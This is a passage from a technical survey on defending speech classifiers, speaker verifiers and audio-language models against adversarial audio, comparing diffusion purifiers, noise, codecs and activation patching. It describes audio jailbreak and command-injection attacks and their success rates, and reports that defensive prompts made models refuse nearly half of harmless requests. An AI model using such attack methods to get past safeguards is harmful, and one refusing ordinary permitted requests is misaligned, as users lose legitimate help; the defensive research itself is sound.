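With too much noise, the purifier can't recover the speech accurately, and accuracy falls on both clean and attacked recordings. The size of the perturbation then hardly matters. At n* = 10, accuracy stays between 63 and 68 per cent for all four perturbation limits, so the purifier presumably causes most of the remaining errors.

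A builder can test on both clean and attacked recordings to tell whether the purifier adds too little noise to remove the attack or loses too much of the speech. If accuracy is high on clean recordings but low on attacked ones, the purifier needs more noise. If accuracy is similarly low on both, it needs less noise or a better denoiser.

Denoising can lose speech by turning a noisy sample into a clean example of the wrong class, such as a clear recording of the wrong digit. *NADD* (2026), a paper on diffusion purification in general, calls this a "purification error" and illustrates it with data that cluster around two values, 1 and −1. If "five" is at 1 and "nine" is at −1, the denoiser moves each noisy value to whichever is nearer. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a clean "five" ends up as "nine" 2.3 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this happens 16 per cent of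 the time.

The two failures can also combine. If an attacker shifts the "five" from 1 to 0.8, the first error rate rises from 2.3 to 5.5 per cent, even though a shift of 0.2 is small compared with the noise. This may be why, with five steps of AudioPure, accuracy was 96 per cent on clean digits but only 84 per cent under the smallest attack. But the attacker needs good gradients to exploit this weakness. When Wu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a substitute classifier instead, accuracy at five steps was still 94 per cent.

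### A separate noise level for each recording

One n* for all recordings gives an honest user as much noise as an attacker. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, propose adjusting the amount to each input. Their method, SSNI, relies on the score, the gradient of the log-density of clean data. The score points towards more probable data, and its length tends to grow as an input moves away from them. On images, larger adversarial perturbations gave longer scores. The procedure has three steps:

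1. Estimate the score with a pretrained network at several noise levels, average the results, and take the length S(x) of the average.
2. Convert S(x) into a purification step for this input.
3. Add noise up to that step and denoise as usual.

For step 2, the main version uses a smooth switch:

$$t(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+\exp\!\big(-(S(x)-\mu)/\tau\big)}$$

Here t* is the step the purifier would otherwise use for every input, μ is the average of S over 5,000 clean images, τ sets how gradual the switch is, and b lets suspicious inputs receive more than t*. A clean image with an average score length has S(x) = μ, so the denominator is 2 and, ignoring b, the image gets half the usual noise.

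This suggests that clean images should benefit most, and they did. Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three diffusion purifiers and tested them on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an attack that accounted for the whole defence. Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Under an L∞ attack, one purifier gained 4.2 points, but DiffPure gained only 0.65 and the third 0.4, no more than the variation between runs. Under L2 attacks, accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. On larger ImageNet images, DiffPure gained 3.3 points under attack, but purification took about 60 per cent longer.

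When Bai and colleagues applied SSNI to AudioPure for speaker verification in 2026, error rates rose slightly on both genuine and attacked trials, and processing took about twenty times as long. DiffPure usually uses 100 steps, which leaves plenty of room to reduce the noise for a clean image. AudioPure did best in this task with a single step, so it cannot use fewer steps without skipping purification altogether.

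Individual noise levels would make more sense where attacks vary widely in size, as in the digit experiment, where the best setting ranged from one step to five. However, a recording made in a noisy street would probably also have a long score, so SSNI would add still more noise to speech that was already hard to understand.

### Running AudioPure without its denoiser

Bai and colleagues also tested which half of AudioPure protects a speaker verifier. They used ECAPA-TDNN as the verifier and 4,000 pairs of VoxCeleb1 recordings, half from the same speaker and half from different speakers. They ran the attack, MI-FGSM, for 50 steps without accounting for the purifier. MI-FGSM resembles PGD but adds momentum, so each change continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

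They compared the full purifier with a version that adds the noise and stops there. The table gives equal error rates in per cent.

| Purification steps | Full: genuine | Full: attacked | Noise only: genuine | Noise only: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 69.35 | 1.25 | 69.35 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

With one step, noise alone reduced the error on attacked trials from 69.35 to 4.05 per cent, and the full purifier reduced it to 3.85. The difference of 0.2 points is about four errors in 2,000 trials of each kind. A third version scaled the recording down slightly, as forward noising does, but added no noise. It left the error unchanged, so the protection comes from the noise.

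Additional diffusion steps only made the results worse. The attack's L∞ limit was 30 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.0009, so a single step already adds noise with a standard deviation eleven times that limit. With more steps, errors on genuine and attacked trials rise together, as they would if the noise were removing speech information.

But this comparison is weaker evidence against denoising than it appears, because AudioPure's denoiser removed hardly any of the noise. Attacked recordings had a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.5 dB after AudioPure with one step and 12.4 dB after adding only noise of the same strength.

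A likely cause is the fresh noise that the setting β̃₁ = β₁ leaves in the output. With n* = 1, this noise is exactly as strong as the noise that the forward step added. Another possible cause is that Bai and colleagues tested the released AudioPure model on celebrity interviews, although it was presumably trained on one-second spoken digits. This mismatch could explain why the full purifier did worse than noise alone at three steps.

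The experiment therefore supports the claim that a little noise is enough to disrupt small attacks on a verifier. The same study has better evidence on whether a good denoiser would help.

### Learning which noise to add

Random noise disrupts the attack but also damages the voice. Bai and colleagues' Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP) is a neural network designed to find noise that does less damage. Noise is "positive-incentive" if it makes a task easier. Formally, the noise ε must reduce the uncertainty H of the task T, so that H(T | ε) < H(T). Noise that leaves the uncertainty unchanged is called pure noise.

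The predictor combines a learned pattern u(x), computed from the recording, with ordinary Gaussian noise z. The main version, PnP-Diff, then mixes the result into the recording in the same way as forward noising:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\lambda\,u(x)+\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;z,\qquad \hat x=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon(x)$$

Bai and colleagues set λ = 0.7 to divide the noise energy about equally between the learned part, u(x), and the random part, z. However, their formula scales u(x) to a total length of 1. Taken literally, this would make the learned part more than a hundred times weaker than the random part in a one-second clip, so anyone rebuilding the method should probably scale u(x) to the same average level per sample as z.

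Training the predictor requires a speaker verifier, whose weights stay fixed, and a supply of attacks on it:

1. Take a clean recording x and compute an attacked version of it.
2. Predict noise for each of the two and mix it in, which gives two purified recordings, x̂ and x̂ₐ.
3. Use the verifier to measure the similarity s of each purified recording to the original x.
4. Adjust the predictor to reduce

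$$\max\big(0,\;m-s(x,\hat x)\big)+\max\big(0,\;m-s(x,\hat x_a)\big)$$

With m = 0.9, each term becomes zero once the similarity reaches 0.9. The first term preserves the voice in clean recordings, and the second moves attacked recordings back towards the voice they had before the attack. An extra penalty limits the energy of the noise. The theory of positive-incentive noise requires probability densities that a verifier doesn't provide, so these similarity scores replace them.

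Denoising is optional because the recording is evaluated during training with the noise still in it. If the verifier already recognises the right voice in x̂, removing the noise is unnecessary. A purifier trained this way is more task-specific than AudioPure, since its output is judged only by the verifier's results, and neither of the two terms rewards clear words or pleasant sound.

The predictor transferred to other verifiers. Bai and colleagues trained it on attacks against ECAPA-TDNN, then tested it with three other verifiers, using attacks computed for each. Equal error rates under attack fell from 57–70 per cent to 0.7–2.9 per cent. But all four verifiers take the same kind of spectrogram as input, so this isn't evidence that the noise would suit a speech recogniser.

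### Diffusion, codecs and noise compared

Bai and colleagues ran all the purifiers on the same trials with ECAPA-TDNN, using one diffusion step for AudioPure. The first four columns of the table give equal error rates in per cent. Each white-box figure is an average over attacks of 10, 50 and 200 steps that were computed without regard to the purifier. The last column gives the attack success rate of FAKEBOB, the query-based black-box attack.

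| Purifier | Genuine | MI-FGSM | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ | FAKEBOB success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 59.08 | 63.67 | 59.70 | 76.60 |
| DAP | 1.65 | 19.25 | 17.72 | 12.88 | 6.40 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 2.87 |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 2.95 | 3.85 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 3.20 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.005 | 2.20 | 3.95 | 3.48 | 3.40 | 4.07 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
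| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 4.35 | 5.13 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 2.53 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50 | 7.77 | 7.63 | 6.68 | 5.67 |
| Descript Audio Codec | 1.70 | 13.72 | 13.52 | 11.12 | 3.33 |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35 | 7.82 | 7.95 | 7.73 | 2.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 5.88 | 5.75 | 5.43 | 3.07 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75 | 3.58 | 3.25 | 3.02 | 3.40 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40 | 3.50 | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.40 |

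Learning the noise helps most on genuine trials. One-step PnP-Diff has an error of 1.75 per cent on these trials, compared with 2.95 per cent for Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, while the two methods' errors under white-box attack differ by less than half a percentage point. PnP-Gaussian, which adds the learned noise directly to the recording without the diffusion weights, is worse than Gaussian noise of 0.01 in nearly every column. Controlling the amount of noise seems to matter at least as much as learning its shape.

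DAP and the Descript codec preserve genuine voices best but leave much of the attack in place. SpeechTokenizer and AcademiCodec remove more of the attack, but even the lightest plain noise does better than either on both genuine trials and white-box attacks.

FAKEBOB's perturbations can be larger than those of the white-box attacks, up to about 0.005. Its success rate fell from 4.07 to 2.53 per cent as the standard deviation of the added noise rose from 0.005 to 0.02, although the strongest of the three noise levels performed worst on genuine trials. Larger attacks also needed more noise in the digit table. But the success rate counts only accepted impostors, so a purifier that lowers every similarity score also does well on it. AcademiCodec ties for the lowest rate, 2.40 per cent, but has the highest error on genuine trials.

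The ranking holds only for attackers who ignore the purifier. When Bai and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through the defence, plain noise lost much more of its protection than AudioPure did.

### What denoising does for the sound

PnP-Diff's output follows the diffusion schedule, so a denoiser can be added after it. Bai and colleagues tried the released AudioPure denoiser and a DiffWave network they trained to remove the predictor's own noise. The table covers attacked VoxCeleb recordings, except for one column on clean audiobooks. A higher PESQ score means better sound quality.

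| Purifier | PESQ | Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | Word error rate, attacked (%) | Word error rate, clean audiobooks (%) | Equal error rate, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 34.7 | 4.69 | 3.88 | 69.35 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 1.44 | 12.4 | 8.49 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| AudioPure | 1.44 | 12.5 | 8.64 | 3.20 | 3.85 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.61 | 13.1 | 6.15 | 3.14 | 4.45 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 1.17 | 3.7 | 9.61 | 3.23 | 4.10 |
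| One step + AudioPure denoiser | 1.62 | 13.2 | 5.94 | 3.02 | 4.35 |
| One step + retrained denoiser | 3.59 | 21.1 | 5.80 | 4.83 | 5.45 |

The retrained denoiser made the speech sound far better, raising PESQ from 1.61 to 3.59, close to the score of the unpurified recordings. The signal-to-distortion ratio improved by 8 dB, and STOI, a standard estimate of how intelligible speech is to people, rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

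Denoising helped machines much less. Whisper's word error rate improved slightly on the attacked interviews but rose from 3.14 to 4.83 per cent on the clean audiobooks, higher than with no purifier. Whisper is evidently robust to light noise but less robust to whatever changes the denoiser makes.

The verifier also did slightly worse after denoising, with its error under this attack rising from 4.45 to 5.45 per cent. Most of that increase probably occurred because the denoiser distorts the voice, since the error on genuine trials rose too, from 1.75 to 2.35 per cent. Removing the noise may also have restored a little of the attack's effect. Against non-adaptive attacks, even a call centre where an agent hears the caller may not need a denoiser. If the agent only has to understand the caller, the centre could send the purified version to the verifier and the original to the agent.

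Two-step PnP-Diff sounds much worse than the one-step version because the predictor uses the steeper 50-step noise schedule, whose second step raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to about 0.035.

### Larger attacks and other tasks

The case for leaving out the denoiser comes from one task, where the attacks are small and the protected model tolerates noise well. A verifier reduces a whole recording to one vector, so damage to a few sounds may average out. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises its error on genuine trials by less than two points.

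Larger attacks need more noise, and at some level the protected model stops working without a denoiser. Wu and colleagues tested two noise levels on spoken digits, the lower at least twenty times AudioPure's usual noise. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a recording and takes the most common answer. At the lower level, the ordinary classifier got 30 per cent of clean digits right without denoising and 45 per cent with it. At the higher level, it got 8 per cent right without denoising and 27 per cent with it. A classifier trained on noisy speech got 49 per cent right at the lower level without a denoiser, so an operator who can change the protected model could retrain it instead.

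Speech recognisers also differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) gives an example with the older DeepSpeech recogniser and the test sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". With random noise added to the normal recording, DeepSpeech returned "she had yedark sutin greacy wash water all year", which has five word errors in eleven words. DeepSpeech may make some of these errors even without noise. Adding noise to an attacked version of the recording defeated the attack, but the transcript still had eight errors.

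For audio-language models, noise alone looks effective in the first results. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations that made four models answer harmful spoken questions in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. Adding practically inaudible white noise, 60 dB quieter than the speech, reduced this to between 3 and 8 per cent. With noise 30 dB quieter than the speech, at most about 2 per cent of attacks succeeded. They report that the models stayed almost as helpful on harmless questions.

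However, these attacks were easy to disrupt. The perturbations were about as faint as the weakest noise, and the attack stopped as soon as it had produced one harmful answer, so even a slight change could make the perturbation fail. Peri and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about the noise could still get past it, though less often and with a more audible perturbation.

Noise can also cause the harmful answers it is meant to prevent. Peri and colleagues added random noise to questions that another model, SpeechGPT, had originally answered safely. With three tries per question, 20 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer with noise at 30 dB, and 22 per cent did with the much fainter noise at 60 dB. SpeechGPT's safe behaviour may therefore be so unstable that almost any change to the audio can disrupt it. A purifier that adds new random noise to every request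 gives an attacker a new chance each time they repeat the question. In *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025), random noise produced no harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni, so the effect needs testing on each model.

An audio-language model also uses clean sound for more tasks than a verifier does. A user may ask it about the speaker's mood, the background music or the recording quality, and added hiss could change the answer. Djanibekov and colleagues say that noise strong enough to disrupt attacks inevitably degrades the model's performance. A signal-level jailbreak can use a loud segment of sound instead of a faint perturbation, so the defence may need much more noise than it did for the verifier, which makes a working denoiser more valuable.

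## Placing a purifier in front of an audio-language model

A literature search found no test of a diffusion purifier or a vocoder on an audio-language model, though some may exist, so it is unclear how well either would stop jailbreaks. Researchers have tested simpler transformations, including added noise, filters, noise reduction and codecs, and those results are a baseline that a generative purifier would have to improve on.

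### Assembling the chain

The purifier works on the waveform, before the model computes its mel spectrogram:

1. Decode the file or call to a single-channel waveform.
2. Resample it to the purifier's sampling rate and scale it to the level of the purifier's training data.
3. Cut the recording into overlapping pieces of a length the purifier accepts, purify each piece, and cross-fade where they meet.
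4. Undo the scaling and resample to the model's rate, which is 16 kHz for models built on the Whisper recogniser's encoder.
5. Pad the result to the encoder's window and compute the mel spectrogram with the model's own code.
6. Pass the spectrogram to the unchanged encoder, projector and language model.

Open audio-language models usually use Whisper's encoder, which takes 30 seconds of audio at a time. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) report that the encoder in Qwen2-Audio outputs 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers for each 30-second input, so each vector represents 40 milliseconds of sound.

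Purification should come before the padding. Padding a four-second question to 30 seconds adds 26 seconds of silence, and a purifier that leaves some noise behind would fill that silence with hiss. A strong diffusion model might even generate speech-like sounds there.

Resampling alone can weaken an attack. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lowered the sampling rate from 16 to 14 kHz and raised it again, which removes everything above 7 kHz. This cut the success rate of one attack on Qwen2-Audio from 86 to 11 per cent. If a purifier runs at a lower sampling rate than the model, its measured benefit would include this effect, so a fair test also measures resampling without purification. Converting 16 kHz audio to 24 kHz, as the EnCodec neural codec requires, and back loses almost nothing.

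The audio has often been through a codec before the operator receives it. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) point out that messaging apps re-encode voice notes with Opus and that internet calls use Opus or G.711. A purifier trained only on clean speech may handle compression artifacts badly, so its training and test data should include audio from the real channel.

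In a conversation, the model may process earlier turns again each time it replies. The operator should purify each turn once and store only the purified version. Otherwise, a randomized purifier gives the attacker another chance with every reply.

### What to keep besides the words

A purifier trained only on speech can remove background sounds that an audio-language model needs to answer a user's question. DiffWave, for example, removed the sound of a running tap from recordings of spoken digits. This may help a speech recogniser, but an audio-language model could then no longer answer a question about the tap.

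Also training the purifier on music and environmental sounds would reduce this loss, but might make attacks harder to remove. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), attacks hidden in music or in sounds such as birdsong and rain worked about as well as attacks hidden in speech. On one model, SALMONN, they succeeded in at least 84 per cent of trials with every type of carrier sound. A purifier that preserves music has to separate the attacker's changes from sound that varies far more than speech.

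An operator could also use a speech-only purifier in a product where only the words matter, such as a voice assistant that books appointments. Deciding whether to purify for the whole product would be safer than deciding for each request. If questions about music bypassed the purifier, an attacker could include one to avoid purification.

### Why results from older speech tasks may not carry over

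Most of the purifiers tested on speech commands and speaker verification were built to remove small perturbations. AdvWave, one of the attacks in Jin and colleagues' tests, instead appends a noise segment of about 2.8 seconds to the request. With a small purification step n*, a diffusion purifier would probably leave much of a loud segment intact. With a large n*, one trained on speech might erase the segment or replace it with invented speech, which the language model could process as part of the request. Cutting out long stretches without speech would be simpler, but it would also remove sounds that a user wants to ask about.

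Some attack sounds may contain something like speech. *I am bad* (2025) reports that attack audio optimised without a size limit encoded a snippet of first-person speech with negative or sinister language. A purifier trained to preserve speech might preserve the snippet too. *I am bad* also found that degrading the audio did not reliably weaken its attacks.

Success is also harder to judge than with a digit classifier, which returns one of ten answers that can be checked against the right one. An audio-language model writes free text, and after purification it may refuse, give a harmful answer, answer a question it misheard or produce nonsense. Attack success rate counts only the harmful answers, so it does not distinguish a refusal from nonsense.

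An attack may also obscure the words that would trigger a refusal. When Djanibekov and colleagues had Whisper transcribe their attacked recordings, the word error rate was between 6 and 17 per cent, depending on the topic, and sensitive words were affected most. In one request, Whisper transcribed "bomb" as "van". A purifier that restores the missing word might also restore the refusal. If the purifier produced a more common word instead, the model would answer the wrong question, and a test that counts only unsafe answers would score this as a successful defence.

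Even a perfect purifier only gives the model the request as the user spoke it, so the model's own safety training has to produce the refusal. In Feng and colleagues' study, ten open models gave unsafe answers to 7 per cent of plain harmful requests, and a purifier cannot legitimately reduce that figure.

### Noise and simple filters as the bar to beat

Jin and colleagues provide the most useful baseline. They converted 520 harmful written requests to speech and attacked four open models, computing the attacks without regard to any defence. They then tried three simple transformations:

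- **Gaussian noise** with a standard deviation of 0.01.
- **Smoothing**, which replaces each sample with an average of its neighbours.
- **Resampling** from 16 to 14 kHz and back.

Their own defence, ALMGuard, adds a fixed, precomputed pattern to selected bands of the mel spectrogram instead of purifying the audio. The pattern is meant to steer the model towards refusing.

The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio. The five attack columns give success rates in per cent. AdvWave-P spreads a perturbation over the speech, and the prefix attack puts one universal sound, taken from *I am bad*, before the request. In the rewriting attack, a second language model repeatedly rewords the request, and the persuasion attack uses persuasive arguments. The last two columns cover harmless inputs, for which another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

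| Defence | AdvWave | AdvWave-P | Prefix | Rewriting | Persuasion | Word error rate (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 6.85 | 6.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.7 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 40.4 | 50.3 | 12.14 | 5.65 |
| Smoothing | 7.1 | 29.2 | 46.7 | 40.6 | 49.7 | 8.72 | 5.55 |
| Resampling | 10.6 | 34.8 | 8.6 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 7.85 | 5.85 |
| ALMGuard | 3.1 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 8.70 | 5.69 |

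Gaussian noise stopped most of the signal-level attacks but nearly doubled the word error rate. A generative purifier for Qwen2-Audio would be worth having if it stopped as many attacks and kept the word error rate close to 6.85 per cent. ALMGuard already comes close to this, with a word error rate of 8.70 per cent.

The right noise level appears to differ from that in older tasks. In AudioPure's digit tests, the best noise had a standard deviation of at least 2.4 times the attack's limit. AdvWave-P has a limit of 0.03, so the same ratio would give noise of about 0.07, nearly as loud as ordinary speech. But noise of 0.01 was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 81 to 14 per cent. Much of the difference may arise because the attacker computed gradients through the purifier in the digit tests but ignored the defence here.

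No single transformation was best against everything. Resampling beat noise against the prefix attack, while smoothing hardly affected it.

The effect of noise also depended on the model. In the next table, each cell gives the figure without noise and then with it.

| Model | AdvWave (%) | AdvWave-P (%) | Prefix (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.4 → 3.7 | 80.8 → 13.6 | 54.3 → 18.1 | 6.25 → 5.65 |
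| LLaMA-Omni | 78.1 → 54.8 | 79.0 → 54.6 | 26.9 → 20.7 | 4.95 → 4.67 |
| Lyra-Base | 23.1 → 0.2 | 83.8 → 16.2 | 10.0 → 5.5 | 2.81 → 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26.4 → 1.4 | 30.4 → 5.2 | 26.0 → 17.4 | 7.26 → 7.27 |

On LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave and AdvWave-P still succeeded between 53 and 57 per cent of the time after noise, smoothing or resampling. Such different transformations are unlikely to weaken an attack equally, so they may have removed most of its effect, leaving the rate at which LLaMA-Omni answers these requests without an attack.

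Other evidence points against this explanation. The prefix attack succeeded on only 27 per cent of requests without any defence, which is odd if the model answers half of them without an attack. Djanibekov and colleagues also got no harmful answers from LLaMA-Omni with clean speech, although they judged the answers differently. Results for the same requests without an attack would settle the matter, but Jin and colleagues' comparison does not include them. A builder should measure these first, because they show how much a purifier could achieve.

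Noise did not lower the answer score of Qwen2.5-Omni, which had the highest score of the four models, so a better denoiser would have little to restore, at least for the questions in this benchmark. The main room for improvement is in defending against the prefix attack, which still succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

All these figures come from single runs. The attacks were also not designed to overcome the defence, and the simple transformations did far worse in a separate test against attacks that were.

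### Codecs in front of the model

The test closest to generative purification uses EnCodec, a neural audio codec. Sadasivan and colleagues computed noises that made Qwen2-Audio output an attacker's command, such as one to delete calendar events. The attack succeeded every time with clips of two or four seconds. According to Roh and colleagues, EnCodec compression stopped it almost completely, and Sadasivan and colleagues called neural codecs the most effective defence.

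This is encouraging, but an injected command is easier to disrupt than a jailbreak. The model had to output the attacker's exact words, so a small disturbance could spoil the result, while a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers that reveal the forbidden information. The noise was also the only input, with no user speaking, so a builder would need to test separately how EnCodec affects ordinary requests.

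Roh and colleagues tested non-neural codecs and also counted only exact matches with the attacker's phrase. They compared a perturbation of the waveform with one designed to survive compression. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for 50 spoken banking requests, with each codec at 64 kbit/s.

| Codec | Qwen2-Audio, waveform perturbation | Qwen2-Audio, compression-resistant | Qwen2.5-Omni, compression-resistant |
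|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 24 | 80 | 76 |
| MP3 | 22 | 74 | 80 |
| AAC | 0 | 2 | 54 |

The same AAC codec almost eliminated the resistant attack on one model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time on another. Operators therefore need to retest a codec that works with one model before using it with a different one.

These perturbations were clearly audible, with a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 6 dB. About 88 per cent of their energy lay below 4 kHz, where codecs allocate most of their bits to preserve speech and music. A purifier would also struggle to remove the perturbations, since it can't discard that range without losing the words. Vocoders have a similar weakness because they tend to reproduce whatever the mel spectrogram contains.

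Roh and colleagues suggest using a codec of a different design to detect such attacks, but leave that to future work.

### Noise reduction and repaired activations

Djanibekov and colleagues tested a general noise-reduction algorithm that predates diffusion purifiers in front of Qwen2-Audio. They recorded 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices each and spread adversarial perturbations over the speech. Noise reduction lowered the attack success rate from about 80 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

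They also used the denoised audio in a method called activation patching. An activation is the output of one neuron inside the model. If an attack works by disturbing a small set of sensitive neurons, resetting those neurons might stop it without altering the rest of the recording. To find them, Djanibekov and colleagues compute the average change in each neuron i over the L positions of the sequence:

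$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big|$$

A deployed system does not have the clean recording x, so a denoised copy takes its place. The procedure then becomes:

1. Denoise the incoming recording.
2. Run the model on the incoming and the denoised versions, and compare the activations.
3. Select the neurons that changed most, for example the top 5 per cent.
4. Run the incoming version again, replacing the activations of those neurons with the ones from the denoised version.

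These three runs match the tripled computation that Djanibekov and colleagues report. The group patched either the audio encoder or the language model. In the table below, the chat score ranges from 1 to 10 and covers questions about speech, sounds and music. The last two columns give word error rates in per cent on clear and more difficult speech.

| Defence | Attacks stopped (%) | Chat score | Clear speech | Difficult speech |
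|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 | 5.25 |
| White noise, lowest level | 97.6 | 5.96 | 7.25 | 21.30 |
| Noise reduction alone | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 | 6.80 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9 | 6.41 | 2.86 | 6.27 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3 | 6.80 | 3.15 | 5.89 |
| Adding a constant to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100 | 5.97 | 85.93 | 90.68 |

Noise reduction was better than added noise in every column. In speaker verification, by contrast, added noise gave nearly all the protection and denoising helped little. Noise reduction is also a second baseline for a diffusion purifier, and a harder one to beat than added noise. A purifier that stopped 99 per cent of these attacks would only match it, so it would have to do better on the answers to harmless questions.

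Patching the language model did not lower the chat score, which makes sense because most of the model still processes the original recording, including the tone and background sounds that noise reduction would weaken.

The security and quality figures for patching come from different set-ups. To measure how many attacks patching stopped, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from the true clean recordings, which a deployed system never has. They used denoised audio to measure quality on harmless inputs. The security figures therefore show what patching can do with a perfect purifier. The real denoiser stopped 99 per cent of attacks by itself, so patching with denoised audio may be almost as secure, but this still needs measuring.

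The security figure in the last row of the table is misleading. Adding a constant to a few encoder neurons was scored as stopping every attack, but the model then got 86 per cent of words wrong even in clear speech. The judge looked for set phrases of agreement or refusal, so it could count nonsense as a safe answer.

A diffusion purifier could replace the noise-reduction algorithm in step 1. Its mistakes would matter less than in ordinary purification, because only a small share of the activations would come from the purified copy. The process would be slow, since the purifier would add its delay to the time taken by three runs of the model.

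*CoDefend* (2025) combines a purifier with an optimised text prompt to defend models that take images and text. The purifier is a diffusion model fine-tuned on pairs of attacked and clean images, and the prompt helps the defended model resist attacks. A similar design for audio would use the purifier against perturbations and the prompt against harmful wording. But the purifier would learn from a fixed collection of attacks, which was Conv-TasNet's weakness on spoken digits.

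### Jailbreaks in clean speech

A purifier is meant to preserve the words, so it should do little against semantic jailbreaks. Jin and colleagues' results fit this. The persuasion attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time with added noise and 47.6 per cent without it, a difference of four out of 145 persuasive prompts that is probably due to chance. Smoothing and resampling had no clear effect either.

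Noise can make some of these attacks stronger. One attack puts examples of harmful answers in the text accompanying the audio. On Lyra-Base, adding noise to the spoken request raised the attack's success rate from 43 to 55 per cent, a change too large to be chance with 520 requests. Perhaps the noise obscured the words that would have led the model to refuse. A purifier that blurs consonants could have the same effect.

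Attacks that use accent, emotion or speaking style are about as difficult for a purifier. Feng and colleagues generated several spoken versions of each request. Across ten models, at least one version got an unsafe answer for 46 per cent of requests.

*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) examines attacks that use the rhythm and melody of speech. In a pilot test on Qwen2-Audio with a smoothing defence, attacks still succeeded 9.5 per cent of the time, and the defence wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless requests. The paper does not claim to have shown that the defence works.

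Defences that examine the request itself do better against semantic attacks, but they also reject more legitimate requests. The table gives percentages averaged over Feng and colleagues' ten models. VoiceShield is a separate classifier that screens the audio, and the defensive prompt is a written instruction to the model.

| Defence | Request wrapped in a story | Varied voices | Harmless requests refused |
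|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 45.8 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 16.2 | 44.1 | 30.7 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 9.8 | 46.1 |

The defensive prompt stopped most attacks of both kinds, but the models then refused nearly half of harmless requests. Jin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they reminded Qwen2-Audio to behave responsibly. Its word error rate on ordinary transcription rose from 7 to 33 per cent, probably because it refused to transcribe some recordings.

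An operator who needs protection against both signal-level and semantic attacks could combine a purifier with one of these defences. ALMGuard's protective pattern is itself a perturbation, so the operator has to add it to the spectrogram after purification, or the purifier may remove it.

### A test plan

The tests should cover five set-ups: the unprotected model, resampling alone, Gaussian noise, ordinary noise reduction and the purifier. All five should use the same recordings, because error rates from different papers are hard to compare. On LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, for example, Jin and colleagues report a word error rate of 6.85 per cent for Qwen2-Audio without a defence, while Djanibekov and colleagues report 2.64 per cent.

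| Input | What a good purifier should achieve |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | The same rate of unsafe answers as without it |
| Perturbations over the speech, at several limits | A rate close to that of plain requests |
| Noise segments before or after the speech | A rate close to that of plain requests |
| Attacks carried by music or sound effects | A rate close to that of plain requests |
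| Persuasion, role play and stories | Little or no change |
| Changes of accent, emotion or speaking rate | Little or no change |
| Harmless requests, some with alarming words | No additional refusals |
| Transcription of clear and difficult speech | Almost the same word error rate |
| Questions about speakers, tone, sounds and music | Equally good answers, scored separately for each kind |

The persuasion attacks serve as a check on the purifier. If their success rate falls sharply, the purifier has probably damaged the words, and the transcription results should confirm it.

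Each answer to a harmful request should be classed as unsafe, a refusal, or unrelated to the request. A growing number of unrelated answers means that the model can no longer interpret the speech. A language model can classify the answers, with a person checking a sample. The refusal rate on harmless requests should be compared with the unprotected model's, since Feng and colleagues' models already refused 17 per cent of them.

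A purifier that uses random numbers needs several runs on each recording. *AudioJailbreak* ran every prompt ten times and reported both the share of successful trials and the share of prompts that succeeded at least once. These two figures can differ greatly. An attack with an independent 3.7 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 31 per cent of the time.

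The number of requests limits how small a difference the tests can detect. With 100 requests, a measured attack success rate of 10 per cent is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so a purifier that leaves 8 per cent of attacks successful is not clearly better than noise that leaves 12 per cent.

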